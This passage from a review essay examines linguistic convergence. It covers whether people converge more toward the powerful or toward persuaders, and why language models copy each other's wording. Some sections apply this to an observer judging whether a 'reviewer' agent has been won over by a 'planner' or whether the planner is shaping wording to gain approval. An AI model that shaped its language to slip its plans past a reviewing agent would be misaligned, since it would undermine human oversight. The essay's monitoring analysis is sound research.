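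Some convergence remained in the court conversations. When the researchers shuffled the replies within each conversation, these scores dropped to zero, so the convergence must have depended on the order of the turns and not just on the general subject. The same test was inconclusive on Wikipedia.

### The power effect after controlling for length

Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reached a similar conclusion with regression. They first used the number of times a speaker used a marker to predict whether the reply would contain it. The slope measures convergence, and in both settings it was steeper when the previous speaker was powerful. The difference was small for Wikipedia, even though the researchers used only the five of their 14 markers that showed the clearest power effects there.

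They then added the length of the previous turn to the model and let the effect of length vary with power and with the number of markers. The last row of the table shows how much power changes the slope in this fuller model.

| | Supreme Court | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Slope after a high-power speaker, ignoring length | 0.416 | 0.424 |
| Slope after a low-power speaker, ignoring length | 0.272 | 0.386 |
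| Difference due to power, controlling for length | −0.103 | 0.001 |

The Wikipedia difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The court difference was significantly negative, so lawyers now appeared to converge with Justices less than Justices converged with them. People in both settings still converged, but no longer more with the powerful than with others.

The reversal in court deserves less weight than the disappearance of the original effect. The difference of −0.103 applies at one reference length, and in the model it shrinks as the previous turn gets longer. Xu and colleagues also controlled for the length of the previous turn but not the length of the reply.

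They suggest that the original effect arose because powerful people speak at different lengths from others. But the correlations between power and length were tiny, at −0.06 in court and −0.02 on Wikipedia. Unequal length matching, as Gao and colleagues found, is a more likely explanation. The regression also supports this explanation, because the power effect stayed positive in both settings unless the model allowed the length of the previous turn to matter more after a powerful speaker than after a less powerful one.

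Controlling for length may remove part of power's effect. Lawyers may answer a Justice's long question at length because the Justice can rule against them, while a Justice has no need to answer a lawyer's long speech at length. If so, power shapes the exchange through length, but an observer could then detect it by counting words, and the match in function words would add little.

Xu, Cole and Reitter's follow-up, *Linguistic alignment is affected more by lexical surprisal rather than social power*, replaced length with surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable the words in a turn are. The power effect again became non-significant on Wikipedia and negative in court. This result is not fully independent of the one for length, because they added up the surprisal of every word, so longer turns nearly always scored higher. They also controlled for how tightly a marker's uses cluster within a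 turn, which reversed the effect in court, but on Wikipedia people still converged more with the powerful.

### Social networks and followers

Other researchers have linked convergence to less formal kinds of standing. Noble and Fernández treated replies between Wikipedia editors as a network and measured each editor's centrality in two ways. One measure was high for editors with strong ties to other well-connected editors, and the other was high for editors who linked parts of the community that would otherwise be far apart. Convergence toward an editor rose with both measures, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.21. The most central editors on each measure, fewer than 1% of the total, received 0.32 to 0.35 standard deviations more convergence than the rest, a larger gap than the one between admins and non-admins.

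Among these highly central editors, being an admin made no significant difference. Noble and Fernández take this as a sign that informal position can matter more than a title. However, only 119 editors were highly central on one measure and 239 on the other, so the study could have missed a modest effect of adminship.

Their analysis did not control for length, and the way the score is calculated may contribute to the correlation. An editor who has received only one reply scores zero whenever the score is defined, because the marker's rate after the editor used it and its overall rate come from the same reply. Scores based on a few replies are also biased toward zero. Central editors have usually received many replies, so this bias affects them much less.

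If central editors do attract more convergence, it may be because they write in the community's typical style, which others adopt to fit in, rather than because they have power. Noble and Fernández find some support for this, because convergence correlated slightly more with linking distant parts of the network than with having well-connected contacts, which researchers more often use as a measure of power.

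On Twitter, whether power seemed to matter depended on the method. With the coordination score, Doyle and colleagues found no marker on which users converged more with people who had at least 100 times as many followers. With their hierarchical model, they found more convergence toward these people on five of 14 markers, and less on words such as "we" and "us". Unverified users also converged more with verified users than with each other on three markers. The hierarchical model corrects for how common each marker is, but this version did not account for message length. Although tweets were short, a 25-word tweet is much more likely to contain a given marker than a three-word one.

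### Convergence in grammar

If people adapt to the powerful, they might also copy their sentence structure. *Follow my Language! Effect of Power Relations on Syntactic Alignment* (Boghrati and Dehghani, 2018) tested this on the same court and Wikipedia conversations. The study's software turned each sentence into a tree diagram of its grammar and calculated how many changes would turn one tree into another. Sentences whose trees needed fewer changes counted as more similar.

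All their comparisons went in the predicted direction, but the differences were very small. Lawyers' replies resembled the Justices' preceding turns more than Justices' replies resembled the lawyers', by 0.07 standard deviations. Lawyers' replies were also closer to the Chief Justice's grammar than to the other Justices', by 0.16, and closer to the grammar of Justices who later voted against them than to that of supporters, by 0.04. On Wikipedia, non-admins' replies resembled admins' turns more than the reverse by only 0.02, with a confidence interval reaching down to zero. With tens of thousands of exchanges, even differences this small can be statistically significant.

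Two other causes could easily produce effects of this size. Sentences of similar length tend to have similar syntax trees, so if some speakers match length more than others, that could affect measures of grammar as well as of function words. Repeating a word can also repeat the grammar around it. If a lawyer uses "give" again when answering a question about who gave notice to whom, the answer will probably share some of the question's structure.

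Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, show how much repeated words can matter. In two collections of everyday British conversation, of 6,616 and 95,169 turns, they measured how much grammar each turn shared with the other speaker's previous turns. As a baseline, they kept one person's turns in order and replaced the other person's with turns drawn at random from the rest of the collection. They also adjusted for the number of words each pair of turns had in common.

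After this adjustment, people shared less grammar with their partner's last turn than they would have by chance. The shortfall was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It mostly disappeared when people were replying to something their partner had said several turns earlier.

Healey and colleagues think this happens because people reuse words to do something new, such as correct, contrast or object. In one of their examples, someone mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary and the other person replies "Oh bugger Eileen!", which repeats the name but not the sentence structure. Ordinary conversation may therefore make people's grammar diverge, even though people copy each other's sentence structures in experiments where two of them take turns describing pictures.

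The result concerns people in general and does not test the effect of power. But it weakens the case that lawyers defer to Justices by copying their grammar, because Boghrati and Dehghani did not adjust for repeated words. If lawyers repeat the Justices' words more than the Justices repeat theirs, perhaps because the lawyers are answering questions, their grammar will look more similar even without a separate tendency to copy grammar.

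Speakers can also diverge in their use of function words. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) reports such divergence in the Switchboard collection of telephone calls, where other researchers had found convergence with different measures. Callers may diverge because they settle into different roles, with one telling a story and the other listening.

### What a coordination score can show about status

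The court and Wikipedia studies suggest that if one group consistently converges more with another over thousands of exchanges, the two may well differ in power. But the same pattern can come from unequal length matching, so the inference requires comparing replies of similar length. When researchers adjusted for length, most or all of the difference between the powerful and the less powerful disappeared.

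The score adds little information about any particular pair of people. Suppose it identifies the admin correctly 57.7% of the time, and other evidence makes it 80% likely that one of two Wikipedia editors is the admin. If the score points to the same editor, the probability rises to about 85%. If it points to the other editor, the probability falls to about 75%. Even these small changes assume that the two have exchanged enough messages for a reliable score and that the score is independent of the other evidence.

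A high score from a single person is even harder to interpret. That person may have low status, be trying to win over an opponent, or converge with everyone, as the future admins did.

Changes over time are more informative because they remove the effect of personal habits. If someone converges less with colleagues after a promotion, while the colleagues converge more with that person, the change in status is a plausible cause. The evidence would be more convincing if the change also appeared among replies of similar length, since controlling for length removed most of the other results in favour of a power effect. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used this control to repeat the comparison of editors before and after promotion, which is the strongest of those results.

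## Among people, does convergence go with persuasion and agreement?

Persuasion gives both people in a conversation a reason to converge. Someone who comes to agree with another person may start to describe things as that person does. But someone trying to persuade another person may also adopt that person's way of speaking, perhaps to be liked or to be easier to follow. The Supreme Court lawyers may have been doing this when they converged more with the Justices who leaned against them. A speaker who converges could therefore be either the persuader or the persuaded. Researchers have tried to tell which by comparing convergence with outcomes such as confessions, deals and changed opinions.

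### Police interrogations

Richardson, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Language Style Matching and Police Interrogation Outcomes*, studied transcripts of 64 interrogations by a Canadian police force. Suspects confessed in 25 of them. The researchers removed everything after a confession to measure only the conversation leading up to it.

Over whole interrogations, LSM averaged 0.85 when the suspect confessed and 0.86 when the suspect did not, a difference well within chance. The researchers then scored each pair of neighbouring turns, separating the suspect's replies from the interrogator's. Suspects who confessed matched their interrogators more than the interrogators matched them. In the other interrogations, the two matched each other about equally. This contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

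The two results are compatible because language style matching (LSM) calculated over a whole conversation doesn't depend on when each person uses a word. A suspect who uses quantifiers mainly after questions that contain them can have the same LSM as one who uses them at unrelated moments, but will score higher on a turn-by-turn measure.

Over the first 193 turns (the average length of an interrogation), suspects who later confessed matched the interrogator more and more, relative to how much the interrogator matched them. In interrogations where the suspect did not confess, the trend went slightly the other way, which could be due to chance.

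Richardson and colleagues favour the explanation that these suspects gradually accepted the interrogator's version of events and then confessed. They acknowledge that a suspect might instead have decided early on to confess, perhaps because the evidence was strong, and matched the interrogator while waiting for an opportunity. Neither account quite describes persuasion, because a suspect usually knows already whether the accusation is true, and the interrogator mostly changes what the suspect is willing to say. A suspect who confesses falsely has deferred to the interrogator, but the researchers could not check which confessions were true.

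The form of an interrogation may also partly explain the result. A full answer to "Did you take the money from the till?" tends to reuse the question's grammar, whereas the interrogator's next question may be about something else. Suspects close to confessing may simply answer more questions directly. Turn length could also matter, as it did in the studies of power. The researchers added a tiny number to the denominator of the LSM formula to avoid dividing by zero, so any word class that neither speaker uses gets a perfect score. A short question with a one-word answer can therefore look closely matched.

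### Hostage negotiations

Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, analysed nine hostage crises in the United States. They counted four of the negotiations as successful because talking ended the crisis peacefully. Their 18 word categories included both function words and content words, such as words for positive emotion and causes.

They divided each negotiation into six equal periods and correlated the police negotiator's use of each category with the hostage taker's. The average correlation was 0.46 in the successful negotiations and 0.05 in the unsuccessful ones. The average turn-by-turn correlations, however, were almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.04. In the interrogations, by contrast, turn-by-turn matching differed but overall matching did not.

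Taylor and Thomas found that matching stayed steady throughout every successful negotiation and swung widely in every unsuccessful one. The typical swing was 5% of the average level in the successes and 13% in the failures. They suggest that matching drops when one side tries to assert power and the other has to defend its position. They had expected matching to rise toward the end of successes and fall toward the end of failures, but it rose in only two of the four successes and fell in three of the five failures.

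Who followed whom also differed. In the successful negotiations, hostage takers tended to follow the police negotiator's use of positive emotion, the present tense and talk about causes. In the unsuccessful ones, hostage takers led in more categories, including negations and first-person words. As in the interrogations, the police got what they wanted when the other side followed their lead. The two sides in the failed negotiations still matched each other in some ways, such as in their use of negations, which may be how an argument escalates.

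Nine cases is a very small sample, and the significance test for the gap between 0.46 and 0.05 treated the 18 word categories as separate observations. The test therefore shows that the gap extended across many kinds of words, but not that it would appear in another nine crises. The result for steadiness is harder to dismiss. If steadiness had nothing to do with success, there would be only a 1 in 126 chance that the four successful negotiations were also the four steadiest. Still, the researchers noticed this pattern only after the one they had predicted failed to appear.

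### When the influencer converges

Candidates in a televised debate are trying to persuade the audience, not each other. Romero, Swaab and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Mimicry Is Presidential* that matching an opponent's style would help, because it reflects an effort to see the opponent's perspective and makes the speaker's arguments easier to process. Research on how people judge status suggested the opposite. In US presidential debates from 1976 to 2012, candidates who matched their opponent's style rose in the polls.

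The candidate who converged gained influence, which is the opposite of what an observer would expect if convergence showed deference. But that influence was over the voters, not the opponent. Similarly, when two agents argue in front of a judge, an agent that adopts its rival's style might be winning the judge over. The evidence from the debates is only a correlation across ten elections, and many other things move polls in the weeks around a debate.

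Researchers can test cause and effect by telling people to mimic. Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2020), in *When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win*, had 42 pairs of students negotiate a job offer by instant message. Each pair had to settle eight issues, such as salary and location, which were worth different numbers of points to the recruiter and the candidate. The two had opposing interests on some issues, but on others both could gain by trading what mattered less to them for what mattered more. In a third of the pairs, both people were told to copy their partner's words subtly. In another third only one was, and in the rest neither was.

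| | Neither mimicked | One mimicked | Both mimicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average joint points | 6,909 | 9,050 | 10,800 |
| LSM for function words | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Matching of question words | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

People told to mimic their partners individually earned an average of 5,040 points, compared with 3,628 for the others (p = 0.05). People also felt more rapport with partners who had mimicked them, but differences in rapport, trust or liking did not explain the gain in points.

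The instructions raised the matching of function words (LSM), but pairs with higher LSM did not earn more points. Pairs that matched each other's use of question words, such as "how" and "why", did earn more, and this matching statistically accounted for the effect of mimicry on joint points. Muir and colleagues suggest that matching each other's use of questions encourages negotiators to share information and so discover common priorities. If so, the benefit came from exchanging information, which a measure of style would not capture.

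The experiment has two important weaknesses. First, the researchers left ten pairs that failed to agree on all eight issues out of the analysis of points, and in six of those pairs both people had been mimicking. If those were the hardest negotiations, removing them would make the remaining mimicking pairs look more successful even if mimicry had no effect. Second, the instructions differed in more than mimicry. The researchers advised mimics to build rapport and everyone else to concentrate on their own plan and best outcome, and that focus on one's own outcome could by itself lead to fewer useful trades.

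An earlier experiment by Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky, on which Muir and colleagues based their instructions, more clearly supports the idea that the influencer may be the one who converges. Negotiators who deliberately copied their partners' mannerisms face to face scored more points than those partners.

### Changed minds on Reddit

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a symbol and explain why. The symbol marks a change of opinion, whereas people can accept a deal in a negotiation without changing theirs. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) used more than 20,000 of these discussions to study what successful replies have in common.

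The study compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, one of which had earned the symbol. A model that used only the relationship between the reply's language and the post's picked the successful reply 65.1% of the time. A model that used the words of the replies picked it 59.6% of the time. The most predictive feature was how much the reply's wording differed from the post's, and replies that differed more did better.

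Different wording may only mean that the reply contained something new, so this finding may not contradict the idea that persuaders should converge. Someone who posts that drivers should choose their own speed is unlikely to be persuaded by a reply that mostly repeats the post. A reply about insurance claims or collisions needs words that the post lacks, but its writer could still match the poster's sentence style. Tan and colleagues do not claim that different wording caused anyone to change their mind.

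The comparison also measures only how closely the challenger's reply resembles the original post. It cannot show whether posters adopted the challenger's wording once they were persuaded, which is what an observer of the planner and the reviewer would want to know.

The forum also shows why that would be difficult to measure. Tan and colleagues found that challengers who replied to the poster a few times were more likely to succeed, but that with further replies the chance fell almost to zero. Among 129 challengers who wrote six or more replies in a back-and-forth with the poster, none succeeded. A coordination score for one pair needs far more exchanges than that, so the only conversations long enough to score would be ones in which persuasion had failed.

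### Power and context

Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues (2019), in *The Cooperation Link*, tested whether the effect of matching depends on the situation. They propose that people have expectations about who will mimic whom, and that a conversation suffers when someone violates them. For instance, people expect equals to mimic each other when they are friendly but not when they are competing.

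In the first of three experiments, 40 pairs worked with maps. One person described a route and the other drew it. In the final round, one map lacked a street, and a pair succeeded if both people noticed the difference. In half of the pairs, the two people took turns directing. In the other half, the same person always directed and so had more control. Of the 20 pairs that took turns, 17 succeeded. Their LSM was higher than that of the three that failed, but not significantly. Only two of the 20 pairs with a fixed director succeeded. Their LSM averaged 0.78, compared with 0.88 for the 18 that failed. The researchers concluded that the link between matching and success depends on power, but two pairs are too few to show what successful unequal pairs are like.

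The second experiment used a job negotiation like the one in Muir and colleagues' study, this time with 80 pairs. Half the pairs were told to cooperate and half to compete. In the unequal pairs, the employer could see some of the employee's points, but the employee could not see any of the employer's. A pair succeeded if it agreed on all eight issues within 30 minutes.

| Negotiation | LSM in pairs that agreed | LSM in pairs that did not | Pairs that did not agree |
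|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, equal power | 0.86 | 0.84 | 7 |
| Cooperative, unequal power | 0.86 | 0.91 | 7 |
| Competitive, equal power | 0.83 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Competitive, unequal power | 0.89 | 0.71 | 3 |

As the researchers had predicted, matching went with success when equals cooperated and when unequals competed, and with failure in the other two situations. The gap in the last row is by far the largest, but it depends on three pairs.

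In the third experiment, 80 students each had a competitive negotiation with one partner and a friendly chat with another. The researchers created unequal pairs by having one person write about a time they had power over someone and the other about a time someone had power over them. In the negotiations, matching again went with success when power was unequal and with failure when it was equal. This repeated pattern is the best evidence in the paper.

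The effects could still be much smaller than they look. The researchers calculated their sample size by counting people, but each pair has only one LSM score, so the first experiment had 40 observations instead of the 64 they needed. In the second experiment, the baseline LSM for random pairs of speakers averaged 0.84. Among cooperating equals, the pairs that succeeded and the pairs that failed both scored about the same as random pairs.

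LSM doesn't show who adapted to whom, so a high score between an employer and an employee might mean that the employee was deferring to the employer or that the employer was trying to win over the employee.

### Couples and the problem of small studies

In one of the best-known studies of LSM, *Language style matching predicts relationship initiation and stability*, Ireland, Slatcher and colleagues (2011) measured LSM in the instant messages of 86 couples. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with above-median LSM were still dating, compared with 53.5% of the rest.

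Bierstetel, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between language style matching and relationship commitment and satisfaction*, tried to explain this. They expected partners with high LSM to be more committed to each other, but not more satisfied. Their first study, of 41 couples, supported the prediction. LSM was linked to one measure of commitment at 0.33 (p = 0.02), on a standardised scale where 0 means no association. In a second study, of 79 couples, the link was 0.17 and not significant.

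They then obtained recordings that three other laboratories had transcribed, and registered their predictions before analysing the recordings. The link with commitment was close to zero in two of the three samples and significantly negative in the third, a group of 95 married couples. Across all five studies, with 766 people in 383 couples, the correlation between LSM and commitment was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15). The correlation with satisfaction, which they had not expected to find, was 0.10, with an interval that just included zero.

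This removes the explanation that the researchers thought most likely for the earlier finding, but it does not refute the finding, because commitment is not the same as staying together. It also shows how misleading a small study of LSM can be. With 41 couples, a correlation has to be above about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.05, a study of that size can reach significance in the predicted direction only by overestimating the correlation at least sixfold. Researchers would need about 780 couples to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

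None of the studies of interrogations, hostage crises or negotiations came close to that number. Unless the true effects are large, their significant results are probably exaggerated, and their non-significant results provide little evidence. The studies also found their effects in different measures of matching: the direction of turn-by-turn matching in the interrogations, the level and steadiness of matching over longer periods in the hostage crises, and the matching of question words in Muir and colleagues' experiment. These differences could be real, since the settings have little in common. But researchers who can examine many measures are likely to find at least one that correlates with success by chance.

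### Persuader, persuaded or just engaged?

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker originally proposed that people match each other's language when they are engaged with each other, even in an argument. This idea fits the mixed results better than either account of persuasion. In experiments by Ireland and Henderson, negotiators with higher language style matching (LSM) were less likely to reach a deal. Bowen, Winczewski and Collins found that higher LSM went with less positive emotion when couples discussed a source of stress in their relationship, but with more when they discussed how to support each other.

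A loss of matching may also be informative. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker found that Richard Nixon's aides generally matched the President's style in the Watergate recordings. The exception was John Dean's last conversation with Nixon, when Dean had stopped supporting the President and believed he was being set up to take the blame. This is a single case, and the change could equally reflect a loss of engagement or deference.

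Who converges toward whom is more informative than how much they converge, but its meaning depends on what each person is trying to do. A suspect who converges toward an interrogator may be about to give in, while a speaker who converges in a debate or negotiation may be gaining influence. If the planner started to write "undo script" because the reviewer did, it might have accepted the reviewer's criticism, or it might be making its plan easier to approve.

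To tell these apart in people, researchers would need to record each person's private opinion before and after the conversation and measure how far each one converged. People being persuaded should converge more when their opinion changes than when it does not, while persuaders could converge without changing their own opinion. None of these studies made that comparison. Their evidence supports treating convergence as a sign that two people are responding to each other, but it does not show which of them, if either, has changed the other's mind.

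## Do language models converge on each other's language, and why?

Language models converge on the language of both people and other models. The way they generate text is enough to produce this convergence, even if neither side has a social reason to adapt.

### How a model copies from the conversation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes the whole conversation so far, including its partner's messages, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The partner's wording can therefore affect every word of the reply.

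Training favours copying because a model learns to predict the next token in documents, and documents often repeat phrases. Suppose "rollback path" appears in one document in 100,000, but half of those documents use it more than once. A model that assigns the phrase a much higher probability after its first appearance will predict those documents better than one that doesn't.

Researchers have traced some of this copying to attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Some of them, called induction heads, do the simplest kind of copying, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes. Suppose the planner has written "the rollback path is load-bearing", and the reviewer's reply has reached "I agree that the rollback". An induction head finds the earlier "rollback" and raises the probability of the word that followed it,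 "path". If the reply does continue with "path", the same process makes "is" more likely, then "load-bearing". One shared word can therefore lead the model to copy a whole phrase, although other parts of the model may favour a different continuation.

A standard test for induction heads uses a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict only by copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens. A random sequence contains no argument and has no author to please, so this kind of copying doesn't require a social motive.

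Models can also copy meaning without copying the words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a separate set of heads that copy whole words or concepts. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A reviewer could therefore take an idea from the planner's message and put it in its own words, so low overlap in wording does not rule out copying.

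Induction heads explain repeated phrases better than they explain similar rates of articles or similar sentence structures. Blevins and colleagues suggest that models match style because they are trained on complete documents that often have a single author. A model would then learn that a text usually continues in the style it began in. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training documents.

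The process resembles priming in people, who are more likely to use language they have recently encountered. But people soon forget the exact words of a conversation, whereas a model can still draw on all the text in its input. Kandra and colleagues suggest that this may be why models keep adapting over long conversations.

Later training could add a more social cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate others more favourably when those others seem similar to them. Eberstadt (2026) suggests in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* that such ratings may reward models for sounding like their users, but the study could not test this.

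### Why two copies of one model start out alike

Two copies of a model have identical parameters, so they calculate the same probabilities for the next word when given the same text. Their sentences may still differ because the software chooses each word partly at random, but the copies tend to phrase things the same way.

In Wang and colleagues' shape-description game, about 98% of a GPT-5 agent's turns contained a term that the other agent also used, whether or not the two had interacted. Part of the reason is that the agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with about seven for people, and a longer turn is more likely to contain a shared term.

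To study convergence between copies of one model, researchers therefore first have to make the copies write differently.

### Conversations between copies of one model

Kandra and colleagues did this with 17 "language personas", each of which described a way of writing. They gave each persona to a copy of GPT-4o and kept the rest of the instructions the same. No agent was instructed to adapt to the others. Each pair of agents then talked about what makes a day a good day, for a total of 136 conversations. They repeated the procedure with Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model.

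The personas made the agents' grammar differ. When the researchers compared how often agents used each grammatical rule, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the most dissimilar agents was 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for Llama, on a scale where 1 means no rules in common.

The agents still converged, and for GPT-4o the effect was nearly as large as in human telephone calls. The Llama agents converged more than people did, though the paper gives two coefficients for them, 0.364 in its text and 0.505 in its table. These mean that the odds of finding a rule in the partner's earlier text were 44% or 66% higher than for an unrelated conversation, compared with 26% for people. Some of the human effect may come from partners sharing a topic, since the calls covered many topics. A shared topic can't explain the agents' convergence, because all their conversations had the same one.

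The steady fall in divergence found between one pair of agents could have happened without either adapting to the other. As a conversation gets longer, the opening instructions may have less effect, and both agents may drift back to the model's usual style, which would make them more alike. The comparison with unrelated conversations is better evidence of adaptation, because agents that were only returning to a common style should resemble agents in unrelated conversations as much as their own partners.

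Twelve of the 136 GPT-4o conversations ended in repeating patterns, and the researchers left them out. If the agents were copying each other in a loop, the reported figure understates how strongly they converge.

In *Can large language models simulate spoken human conversations?* (2025), Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter report that conversations generated by language models showed exaggerated convergence compared with human ones, and that it increased as the conversation went on.

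### Models in place of human speakers

Blevins and colleagues had models continue existing human conversations, taken from 707 everyday dialogues in English-learning material, 1,000 film script conversations and 1,000 radio interviews. A model received at least the first five turns and wrote one speaker's turns from the sixth onward, while the other speaker's turns stayed unchanged. This let the researchers compare each reply with what the original speaker had said at that point and with a random line from the same collection.

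The study tested 16 models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text. The other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. The table gives the results for everyday dialogues.

| Similarity to the previous turn | Random line | Original human reply | Pretrained models | Instruction-tuned models |
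|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words reused | 21% | 24% | 31–34% | 24–30% |
| Overlap in proper nouns | 0.05% | 1.5% | 1.4–2.2% | 3.7–6.7% |
| Function words (LSM) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.49–0.57 |

Models reused significantly more words than the people they replaced in 79% of the 48 combinations of a model with one of the three collections, but they exceeded people on proper nouns in only 35%. In the radio interviews, the overlap in names was 26% for people and 11–14% for pretrained models. The paper also compares reply lengths, but those results are unreliable because its table for the radio interviews repeats the figures for the film scripts.

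The function-word scores partly reflect how often a model uses each class of words overall, rather than how it responds to its partner. Pretrained models scored about 0.69 or 0.70 for quantifiers in everyday dialogues, while people scored 0.59. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Only 27% of the human replies contained a quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will usually match the previous turn because neither has any. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model, by contrast, used more conjunctions than the original speaker in 47% of replies, which lowered its score.

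The models distinguished between the two speakers, so they do more than blend all the text in front of them. On most measures, a model's first reply was more like the earlier turns of the person it was replacing than those of the other person, and the same was true of the original human reply. However, the models repeated names from the latest turn much more than people did.

Blevins and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that larger models converge less. None of the 24 correlations they calculated between model size and convergence was statistically significant, and each used only eight models.

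The effect of instruction tuning is clearer, but its direction depends on the measure. Eberstadt reanalysed the everyday dialogues and measured what share of the grammatical rules in the previous turn reappeared in the reply. Pretrained models reused 14–17% of them and instruction-tuned models 19–26%. But instruction-tuned models also used a greater variety of rules in their replies, which made overlap more likely, even with unrelated turns. Among replies with the same number of rules, instruction tuning lowered the odds of reuse by about 40%.

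Instruction tuning seems to bring a model's tendency to reuse its partner's grammar closer to the human level. At the same number of rules, the odds that a pretrained model reused a grammar rule were 2.0 to 2.5 times those for the original human reply. Five of the eight instruction-tuned models still exceeded people, by 18% to 69%, and the other three showed no detectable difference. Some of this reuse may come from the topic the previous turn and the reply share rather than from the partner's grammar.

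### Conversations between people and models

In the replacement studies, the human side could not react, but *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* used real conversations with ChatGPT, in which either side could adapt to the other. For 100 common nouns, the average coordination score was 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for its users. In two collections of conversations between people, the average was between 0.10 and 0.13.

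ChatGPT's score for function words was also roughly two to three times its users' score in all eight languages studied. In English, users' scores were similar to those of people talking to each other, which suggests that people adapt to a model about as much as to another person.

Answering questions may require a speaker to repeat the asker's nouns, but this does not seem to explain the gap by itself. In human technical-support chats, the people asking for help and the people giving it had nearly identical noun scores (0.104 and 0.103). Length is a more serious problem because long replies have more room to repeat a user's nouns, and the coordination score does not correct for this. The English ChatGPT conversations contained about 430 tokens for each message and reply, compared with about 40 in the support chats.

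The scores showed no consistent rise or fall over the conversation. *Who Accommodates Whom?* examined 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o and found that the model adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users gradually converged on the model's use of pronouns. If agents behave the same way, a reviewer could take on much of a planner's style in its first reply, before they have debated anything. Convergence that early is weak evidence of persuasion or growing deference.

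Models do not converge on every aspect of language. In 148,484 conversations between people and AI from mainland China and Hong Kong, *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found that the two sides converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time. The AI adapted more than the people did.

Sentence complexity is another exception. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four ways, including how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested and how far apart grammatically linked words are. People converged with each other in complexity, especially when working on a task together. In conversations between people and models, none of the four measures showed significant convergence. Automatic copying may therefore affect complexity less than it affects words and phrases, which would make convergence in complexity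 a better sign of influence. The study did not include conversations between models, so agents might still converge in complexity.

### Do agents form shared names?

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 settles on short names for objects with a partner, as people do. Two players saw ten ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. Both then learned which figure was correct and which one the guesser had chosen, and they swapped roles after each round. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds.

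The table compares pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and mixed pairs. Word overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how similar a description is to the pair's previous description of the same figure.

| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first ten rounds | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct choices, last ten rounds | 93% | about 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, last ten rounds | 6 | about 30 | 56 |
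| Word overlap, last ten rounds | 0.43 | 0.30 | about 0.86 |

People shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six and mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater". Pairs of agents used about as many words at the end as at the beginning and usually described the figures' geometry. In mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt.

Jones and colleagues argue that the agents formed conventions by interacting. If the agents had understood each other's descriptions from the start, they would have scored higher than 56% in the first ten rounds. The agents' descriptions also changed less after a correct choice than after a mistake, which suggests that they kept wording that had worked.

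The high word overlap adds little to this argument, because the experiment had no pseudo-pairs. Agents that had never interacted might have described the figures in much the same words, as they did in Wang and colleagues' game. The previous description may also have come from the same agent, so the score counts self-repetition as well as copying from a partner. Because the agents saw the right answer after every round, they could have learned which figure a description meant without adopting any of their partner's wording.

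Wang and colleagues' agents became less accurate as the game went on, although they were right 95% of the time overall. These agents also used GPT-5, but at a higher reasoning setting, which may have made their early descriptions good enough that they had little left to learn. The two studies show that agents can learn to communicate better during a game, but not that they converge on names specific to their partner.

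In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as pairs of people, and 59% of participants thought their AI partner was human. But mixed pairs still chose correctly less often than pairs of people. GPT-5 had matched the general style of human descriptions, but people didn't understand its descriptions as well. Pairs of agents with the same instructions were brief and highly accurate.

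### How high is the baseline?

How similar two models' language will be without any influence depends on the measure. Copies of one model can already score close to the maximum on shared vocabulary. On function words, a model's automatic response to its partner's text may be larger than the differences that status makes among people. Noble and Fernández found that Wikipedia editors' average coordination scores toward admins and non-admins differed by 0.014, while in the other study ChatGPT's score exceeded its users' by 0.033. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in setting and word lists, but an observer who judged a model by human standards could easily mistake its ordinary behaviour for deference.

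A standard based on another model would not be much safer. In the everyday dialogues, the instruction-tuned Gemma models averaged from 0.49 to 0.57 for function-word similarity, and the lowest average was below the score for random lines. An observer who treated any average above 0.55 as suspicious would flag all eight pretrained models and two of the eight instruction-tuned ones, although none of them had a partner that could respond.

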